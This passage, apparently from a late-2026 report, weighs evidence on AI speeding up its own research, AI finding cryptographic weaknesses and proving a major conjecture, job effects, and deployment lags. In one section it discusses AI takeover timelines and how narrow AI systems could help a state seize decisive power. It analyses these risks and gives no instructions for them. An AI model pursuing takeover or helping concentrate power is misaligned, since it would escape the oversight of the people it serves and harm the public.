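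That result is out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the follow-up's result as a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) considers this estimate unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

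Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but again depend on people judging their own productivity accurately. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked, and their speed by a factor of three. METR gave tentative reasons to think the answers were too high. The gap between value and speed is still plausible, since AI often helps people do low-value work they would otherwise have skipped.

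Counts of code are objective, but they are a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone give researchers a boost of more than twofold. Others at METR disagree with him.

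Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation, has been sceptical of larger claims. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold boost would mean Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay describes this as very unlikely for the models of the time. By Cotra's reasoning, AI would have had to provide at least a fourfold boost when progress first doubled, and the boost today has to be larger.

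A newer pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the difficulty of finding people who will work without AI by comparing two models. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The total benefit of AI is presumably larger, since both groups used it. However, the pilot used only one task, which a computer can score automatically, and AI does best at that kind of work.

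### Signs beyond one company

METR has also tested public models itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI research requires are improving fast and getting harder to measure. This difficulty can hide an acceleration, because once a model solves nearly every task in a test, even a much better successor can score only slightly higher.

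Another way to look for a speedup is to count discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. These records avoid the main weakness of benchmarks because a discovery has value outside any test. They are less informative about AI research because companies keep their best methods secret. The note was also published before AI proved the most famous of this autumn's mathematical conjectures.

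Progress can speed up without any feedback loop, as it did when companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: Epoch's general index, METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, and an index of mathematical ability. For all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

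The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and it showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. But the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Faster progress in these areas is good evidence that an uneven kind of AI keeps getting stronger, but weaker evidence that AI is catching up as quickly in all the other areas it must master before it counts as superintelligent.

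METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the arrival of reasoning models. The doubling METR found is therefore in addition to much of the earlier acceleration that Epoch dated.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

The measurements cover only the speedup so far. Predicting whether it will grow requires extrapolation, and METR's findings support some extrapolations better than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, because it is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

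For that to happen on a fixed stock of chips, better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must add to total research effort, and the extra effort must produce better models. Davidson thinks recent events show that the first effect is much stronger than he had believed. The second looks somewhat stronger, because labour has sped up progress without a matching acceleration in computing power. This is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of experiments would cancel out almost any gain in labour, although such a shortage could still appear later. Some methods may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers could not discover them until they had more chips.

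Davidson sees only slight new evidence about the third effect. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Davidson is still unsure whether an explosion will happen. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which would be enough for the second premise.

### Forecasts after the METR report

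The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, compares real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over more and more of AI research, leading to superintelligence around the end of 2027. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. In November, after reading METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario.

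Their forecasts moved sharply as a result. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. All six forecasters in the November update now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, the top-expert milestone, will arrive before 2028.

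The group checked its forecast for an SAR in several ways:

| What the method extends into the future | SAR arrives | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement, with no further speedup | July or September 2027 | The recent pace may not last |
| The boost to labour that Anthropic staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the boost |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated to various degrees | Late 2027 | The last tasks may be the hardest to automate |
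| The extra boost to software research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| The group's full model, using only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 | In August the model gave such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use figures from the same company over roughly the same year, and an error in those figures would move several of the dates together. The last method is the most questionable. When something happens that a model considered very unlikely, the few runs that predicted it may have done so for the wrong reasons, and their later predictions may be no better than those of the runs that failed. The group offers several explanations for the model's mistake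 but has not settled on one.

The forecast dates are also sensitive to small changes in an assumed trend. In August the group used a simple model to forecast a narrower milestone, AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI was making programming twice as fast at the time, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) would double every five months, and that the milestone required a twentyfold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the milestone in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, a rate the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027.

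Christiano, who made the case for slow takeoff in 2018, also now expects very rapid AI progress very soon. By Mowshowitz's account, Christiano told Patel in a November interview that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. If AI did take over that soon, it would do so before world output had doubled over a four-year period and before the economic transformation that Christiano had expected to come first.

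Mowshowitz is more cautious. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below even and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. Even without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. In August, the AI Futures forecasters disagreed widely about when AI could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

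The disagreement matters for early disruption because today's uneven systems and their successors will have a decade to spread through the economy if TED-AI is still ten years away, but about a year if it arrives before 2028.

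## Whether uneven abilities are enough to disrupt society

AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't prove for generations, but still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. According to the third premise, ability this uneven is enough to disrupt society. Sceptics reply that most valuable work is a chain of tasks, so a machine that is brilliant at some and unreliable at others will achieve little until its worst abilities improve.

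Kelly and colleagues at Google measured those worst abilities in *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. Their average was 86 percent when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance, which hides how poor its worst can be.

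### The best attempt and the weakest link

How much an AI's worst performance matters depends on the work. Someone searching for a proof or a security flaw needs to succeed only once, and failed attempts use little more than computing time, while someone processing an insurance claim has to get every step right. The table compares the two kinds of work using invented success rates.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 300 attempts | Success on all 20 steps of a job |
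|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Practically zero |
| 50% | Practically certain | About one in a million |
| 97% | Practically certain | 54% |
| 99.9% | Practically certain | 98% |

A system that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore be excellent for search and useless in a job. The best models' single-try scores on *Humanity's First Exam* are close to the 97 percent row, though the models may do better on ordinary tasks, since the exam concentrates on things they get wrong. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that someone can recognise a success in the search, and that nobody corrects mistakes in the job.

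It is sometimes easy to tell whether an AI has succeeded. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that if an AI produces a complete attack on a security system, anyone can run the code to see whether it works. If the AI only claims to have made a known attack somewhat faster, a computer-checked proof helps, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem. Even in fields that suit AI well, people still have to check some results.

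One skill can also matter so much because AI models are cheap to copy. Training a human expert takes years, but a company whose model has acquired a skill can run thousands of copies at once. An AI that is good at hacking could help someone shut down a hospital even if it couldn't run one. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their concern that hospitals and water treatment plants will face many more attacks as AI makes sophisticated hacking cheaper.

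The skill also has to affect something society depends on. Computers have been superhuman at chess for decades with little effect on anyone but chess players. Cryptography, by contrast, protects payments, software updates and state secrets.

The sceptics' argument has a well-known model in economics. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task in its production, multiplied together. If AI does nine tasks perfectly and the tenth is done half as well, the product loses half its value. The model also implies that good work on the tenth task becomes more valuable as the other nine improve, so partial automation could raise the remaining workers' pay.

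This objection is strong where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, as in surgery or running a power station. It is weaker where customers will accept a worse product at a much lower price, or where a company can reorganise the work to remove the difficult step. For example, many people who would once have paid a translator now accept a rough machine translation.

The objection fails for most kinds of damage. A slow human step limits how much good a fast machine can do, but it does not limit harm in the same way, because noticing harm and responding to it also depend on people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the technology of the last century arrives on schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would make worse decisions. The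 paper predicts that AI will speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, much more than fields that need slow experiments. Some institutions would then face very fast change while the tools they might use to respond improved slowly.

### Cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 2 December, the US National Security Agency and two other US bodies jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use.

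Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery.

AI therefore went from devising attacks with no practical effect to finding weaknesses in working systems within about four months. It may have taken less time, since *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic paused its cryptography research in October at the NSA's request. Google and OpenAI reportedly paused theirs in November.

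The NSA and its partners saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. NIST (2026), the agency that sets US civilian standards, nevertheless told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect these newer standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years' time and now aim to do so in the first half of 2027.

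Investors reacted before anyone had reported an attack. Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to Wheatley, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that followed rumours of an even larger AI breakthrough, so the fall is poor evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. But it shows that uncertainty about what AI can do is enough to cause large financial losses.

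Organisations can replace the vulnerable methods, and some have. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of UK internet traffic. But replacing these methods cannot protect data that someone has already copied. In an advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. A stolen payment record may be worthless by then, but a medical history or the name of an intelligence source may still be sensitive in thirty years.

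The weakest-link objection applies to the repair but not to the discovery. To switch a hospital to new cryptography, people have to find every device that uses the old kind, test replacements and install them without interrupting care. AI can help, but it is risky to let a system that gives inconsistent answers to easy questions make unsupervised changes to a live network. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) fears something like the preparations for the year 2000 computer bug, but without the years of planning and testing. He warns that a rushed switch would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Secrecy also makes planning harder, because organisations do not know which of their systems are most exposed.

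This is not yet sectoral disruption, the upending of one field within a year or two. The internet still works and, as a US official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained." The UK has also kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. But if most organisations follow Anthropic and OpenAI's timetable, they will have hurriedly replaced a foundation of the internet within about seven months of the NSA's warning, because of AI that could find the flaws but not carry out the repairs.

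### Mathematics

Mathematics suits AI even better, because a proof needs to work only once and a computer can check it. In November 2026, the Anthropic number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The work took about six weeks. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had publicly estimated that people and AI would settle the problem together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

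The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Members of the Lean community compiled it independently and confirmed that it is correct, but people do not yet understand how it works. Mathematicians usually also want to learn from a proof why something is true and what to study next. AI has so far achieved less at providing these insights than at proving results, and a computer cannot check whether it has succeeded.

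Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions about AI. Almost all replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and so also before the Riemann proof. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3 percent expected getting an academic post to become harder.

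DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents who used AI for research disliked doing so, yet over 60 percent paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often because they feared falling behind colleagues who used it. More than three quarters said the speed of AI progress was wearing down their motivation to do research.

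The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also records intentions, and some of those who expect to leave will stay. Young scientists can also lose confidence for reasons other than AI. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists after the US government changed its science funding in early 2025, and found that the share who thought they would probably remain in academia had dropped by 22 percentage points in six months. Uncertain funding may have made mathematicians more pessimistic as well. But the MIT researchers asked about a change over only a couple of months in 2026, which matches the timing of advances in AI much better than that of the funding changes in early 2025.

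*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) calls the survey results a picture of a dying field. Stated intentions are not enough to support that conclusion, and established mathematicians can have a very different experience. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) writes that AI is a fantastic tool at his stage of career, and that he has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. He still urges mathematicians to work out what they need to protect before they lose it irreversibly.

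Mathematics could lose its next generation of researchers more easily than anything else. Universities can change how they hire and what they reward, but they cannot quickly replace several years' worth of students who left for other careers. If AI-generated proofs accumulate faster than people can understand them, those students would be missing when the field most needed people trained to read proofs.

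Mathematics comes closest to sectoral disruption. Within a few months, AI has taken over some of the work that earned mathematicians the most prestige, and many young researchers have reconsidered their careers. The visual weaknesses that *Humanity's First Exam* found in models hardly matter here, since mathematicians can supply most problems as text. However, AI has disrupted the profession much less than the research, since universities still employ mathematicians and need them to teach, choose problems and interpret the results.

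### Paid work

Most jobs depend on a chain of tasks, so the weakest-link objection should be strongest in the labour market, but the evidence is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US, to track employment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed much less than employment, and the job losses were concentrated where AI tended to replace people's work instead of assisting with it.

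This pattern fits the theory fairly well. Beginners often do well-defined tasks that a supervisor can check, while experienced staff handle the parts that are hard to specify. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a fall in sales. It is less able to rule out other causes that affected beginners in particular occupations. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

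*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either by the end of 2024, and the estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. Both studies can be right, because a small group of beginners can struggle to find jobs while the average worker's pay barely changes. Danish employers may also have responded differently from American ones.

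Both studies cover a period before AI agents could often complete a day's worth of software work, so they can't show how such agents have affected employment or wages in 2026. The question was still contested in late November, when *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) included the possible destruction of millions of jobs. Programming, where AI has improved most, provides some evidence. Narayanan has pointed out that many software teams still need engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code.

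Models still make most of their mistakes on visual problems. These weaknesses hardly matter in mathematics, but they matter more in an office, where an assistant may have to read a badly scanned form, notice that a chart has the wrong scale and click the right button on an unfamiliar screen. An employer cannot always tell which answers are wrong without paying someone to repeat the work.

Job losses are easier to reverse than leaks of secrets, because employers can start hiring beginners again, but the missing experience takes longer to replace. If companies stop training junior staff for five years, they will eventually have fewer senior staff, whom AI has been slowest to replace. On the available figures, a 13 percent relative decline in employment among one age group over nearly three years is too small and too slow to count as sectoral disruption.

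### Many narrow systems together

Each case so far has concerned one kind of skill. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen argue that many narrow systems together could provide a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, control of society could change hands while each system was still far from superintelligent.

AI with uneven abilities could still help a group seize power, because the people in the group can do whatever the AI cannot. A government with an army, a police force and a diplomatic service doesn't need an AI that can command soldiers or negotiate in person. It might still gain a great deal from a few systems that could read its opponents' messages, find flaws in their software and analyse everything it had collected. The weakest-link objection seems to have more force if AI must carry out the whole plan alone, because seizing power is also a chain of tasks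 and a single stage that AI handles badly could ruin it. If a plan had five stages, each with a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the whole plan would work only 59 percent of the time.

Such a combination could also be worth more than its parts. An agency gains little from intercepting messages if it has too few analysts to read them, or from hiring analysts if they have nothing to read. Cheap AI that could both intercept and analyze messages would remove both limits at once.

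The argument is therefore much stronger for states than for AI companies, which lack most of the other necessary parts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats AI-enabled autocracy and extreme concentrations of power as dangers in their own right, and predicts that some of the challenges it describes will come before an aligned superintelligence could help with them.

Rivals are the main obstacle to making a narrow advantage decisive. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography separately, so neither had the discovery to itself for long. Wheatley reports that some experts estimate the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. On that estimate, a narrow advantage would be decisive only if its owner could use it to gain something lasting within roughly three months. Opponents can also use similar systems for defence, and may share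 what they know with one another when threatened.

Governments might try to preserve such an advantage. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the NSA wants researchers at AI companies to get security clearances before they continue work on cryptography, and that it wants the first look at any code-breaking discoveries their models make. Soghoian told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and other security experts doubted the plan was feasible, partly because the companies employ many foreign researchers. Early access to several companies' discoveries would also fall far short of the power to impose one's will on everyone else.

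As far as public evidence shows, nobody has yet combined narrow systems into anything like a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo and Larsen's argument is plausible for a powerful state facing a weaker opponent, such as its own citizens, who have no comparable AI and no army. It is much less convincing for a contest between large states with similarly advanced AI.

### The grade reached by December 2026

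The third premise only just holds for sectoral disruption. AI has upended research in mathematics, and cryptography may follow during 2027 if organisations replace their systems that quickly. The employment studies show at most a smaller and slower change among young workers. In all three cases, people still do the work that is hardest to check.

None of this amounts to a transformation of society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A few narrow skills could transform security or government if a state used them to entrench its power. To transform most paid work, AI would need to be much better at the things it does worst, because even if it got each step right 97 percent of the time, it would complete a twenty-step job without a mistake only about half the time.

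## Whether disruption lags behind capability

AI disrupted mathematical research within months of becoming good at it, partly because mathematicians could start using it immediately. It will take longer to disrupt hospitals and railways. The fourth premise is that people will use uneven AI before superintelligence arrives, which requires the deployment lag (L) to be shorter than the interval before superintelligence (I), or L < I.

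### The lag against the interval

The lags in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on the length of the interval.

| Effect | Lag | Interval of one year | Interval of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to find flaws in old software | 1 month | Before superintelligence | Before superintelligence |
| AI takes over most freelance translation | 6 months | Before | Before |
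| Insurers rebuild claims handling around AI | 3 years | Too late | Before |
| A country rebuilds its power grid with AI's help | 15 years | Too late | Too late |

A change still under way when superintelligence arrives counts as some early disruption, but often less than one might expect. If AI's share of claims handling grows fivefold a year and reaches 100 percent after three years, it is only 4 percent after one year and 20 percent after two.

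The lag starts when AI gains the particular ability an effect requires, which may be long after the interval begins. If AI gains that ability *a* years into the interval, the condition becomes:

a + L < I

For example, if robots become good enough for warehouse work three years into a five-year interval, and warehouses then need three years to install them, the change comes a year too late. Faster AI progress makes this worse, because it shortens both *a* and I but leaves L as it was. If AI improves k times as fast, the condition is a/k + L < I/k, or:

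L < (I − a) / k

If superintelligence arrives in five years and an ability arrives in two, the ability's effect on society has three years to appear before superintelligence. If AI improves three times as fast, the effect has only one year. A change that lags the ability by six months would still come before superintelligence, but one that lags by two years would now come after it.

A fast takeoff therefore most weakens the claim that AI will transform the whole economy early. Economic growth cannot rise tenfold unless organisations in most industries change how they work, because those that change slowly limit overall growth. Disrupting a single sector may require only one profession to change.

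### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for long lags. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they expect large effects. They disagree with forecasters such as Kokotajlo mostly about speed and about whether people will stay in control.

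*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt the products. Narayanan's slides on the paper divide adoption into early use and later adaptation, when people reorganise around the technology. In his example, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adopters use it to make simple apps. Adaptation might then produce software tailored to each user.

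Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas reforming an institution or a law often requires many people to act together and may not happen at all. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise it.

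People who expect disruption to lag behind AI capability use the electrification of factories as their historical model. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David described how American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about four decades after the first central power stations opened. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

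Narayanan and Kapoor also give the more recent example of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Nearly a year after their introduction, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason this way. The example supports the argument that a good model is not yet a useful product, but it also shows that a company can sometimes end a long lag with one change to the interface.

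Kokotajlo's own record is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years up to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. Someone who forecasts AI's capabilities well can evidently still misjudge how people will use them.

The two men predict slow effects even if AI abilities keep rising fast, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Their position is consistent, and only evidence about adoption can refute it, so this autumn's mathematical proofs do not.

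Their view is more compatible with early disruption than it sounds. They reject a fast takeoff and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, ordinary AI will transform society over several decades without superintelligence arriving first. The fourth premise fails only if they are right about lags and wrong about how fast AI can improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against combining parts of their view with parts of *AI 2027*, because the two rest on very different accounts of how technology affects society. But a company could build superintelligence while air traffic controllers still use equipment from the 1960s. The two views would conflict here only if AI had to learn from ordinary workplaces to keep improving. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, asks what would follow if nobody could develop AGI in isolation from the world. Superintelligence would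 then have to wait for adoption, and the interval before it arrives could not be much shorter than the adoption lags.

The 2025 guide held that AI could not remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design, but Narayanan later allowed for an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, he said the framework was correct unless there was a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR reported its doubling of progress at Anthropic four months later, so researchers may find out fairly soon whether his exception applies.

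### Approvals, factories and chips

Some of the delay doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of trials in patients. If AI cuts the laboratory work to a month, the drug still takes just over six years, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients recover or develop side effects. Regulators could accept shorter trials, but they would know less about the drugs they approved.

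Physical production is also slow. A chip factory takes years to build, and a robot that can do a job is of little use until a factory makes thousands of copies. Some processes, such as a growing season or a childhood, can hardly speed up at all. As AI makes some things cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on the rest, so the slow sectors have more influence on overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

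Even purely digital work requires chips, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many agents the chips built with that memory could run at once.

If those agents ran nonstop on today's best models, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, about as much as four full-time employees, so the estimate corresponds to 33 million to 170 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion.

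Counting the hours agents work overstates what they accomplish, since they waste some of those hours on mistakes such as misreading a form. The chips also need buildings and power. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including cooling, ten million of them need 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, and a utility cannot build that much capacity in a year. Li and Bye acknowledge that building data centres could delay the hardware's use.

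The supply of computing power is nevertheless growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that capacity to run agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Over one year, a shortage could keep the best models out of many workplaces. If these growth rates continue for five years, chips look like a smaller obstacle than the procedures of hospitals and governments.

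AI companies also decide how to divide their chips between research and customers. A chip that trains or tests the next model cannot serve customers at the same time, so a company that puts more of its computing power into research may both shorten the interval and lengthen the lag.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

To switch to electric power, a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rewire the building, but a company today can add AI to software its staff already use and switch to a better model overnight when one comes out. Mathematicians have adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that 4 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25 percent did in August. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit it, but 6 percent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the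 research.

AI can also do some of the work of installing itself. Let m be the part of the lag that consists of work AI can do, such as rewriting old software, and h the part it cannot speed up, such as negotiating with a union. If AI does its part s times as fast as people would, then:

L = h + m/s

An insurer with a three-year lag might face one year of software work and two years of approvals and retraining. If AI does the software work ten times as fast, the lag falls only to 2.1 years. With the same speedup, a translation agency with five months of software work and one month of other work would cut its lag from six months to six weeks. Self-installation therefore helps most where the lag was already short, which again favours sectoral disruption over society-wide transformation.

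Even in a field that suits AI, such as programming, *h* can persist. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

The third reply is that AI will be too profitable to refuse. If one insurer uses it to cut costs by 40 percent, its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. New companies can move faster still, since they have no old systems to replace and no staff to retrain. This argument is persuasive for industries in which customers can easily switch, but much less so for public hospitals, courts and monopolies. Even without that kind of competition, a government that fears a rival's army may adopt military AI quickly.

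High returns can also be a reason to wait. Suppose a company needs 18 months to install today's AI. If it instead waits a year for a model that takes only three months to install, it finishes three months sooner and has a better system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI able to step into a remote worker's job would arrive before companies had finished integrating weaker models, so its economic effects might come in a jump.

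This is too strong for tools that people can learn to use in an afternoon, but for other kinds of AI it is a serious problem for the fourth premise. Uneven AI is the hardest to adopt, because someone has to rearrange the work around its weaknesses. By the time AI can fit into a company as easily as a new employee, it will have few such weaknesses left, and superintelligence may be close.

### What growth models assume

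Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), by Erdil and colleagues, connects AI progress to the whole economy. Investors pay for chips and research, which increase effective compute and let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The extra output then pays for more investment. In typical runs, economic growth passes 20 percent a year well before AI can do every task.

The result depends on the assumptions that enough effective compute eventually automates all work, and that investors look far ahead and spend whatever best serves long-run consumption, although building faster costs them more. It also depends on tasks being complements, so that the ones AI cannot do limit the value of the rest. The basic version further assumes that companies use AI for a task as soon as it can do the task and they have the chips to run it, without years of approvals or reorganisation.

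A much simpler calculation shows how much that last assumption matters. Suppose AI takes over half of all work and everyone it replaces moves to the other half. Twice as many people can then do each remaining task, and if total output rises in proportion to that number, output doubles.

| Share of work AI takes over | Total output | Added annual growth if this takes 3 years | Added annual growth if this takes 20 years |
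|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as large | 13% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 2 times | 26% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 115% | 12% |

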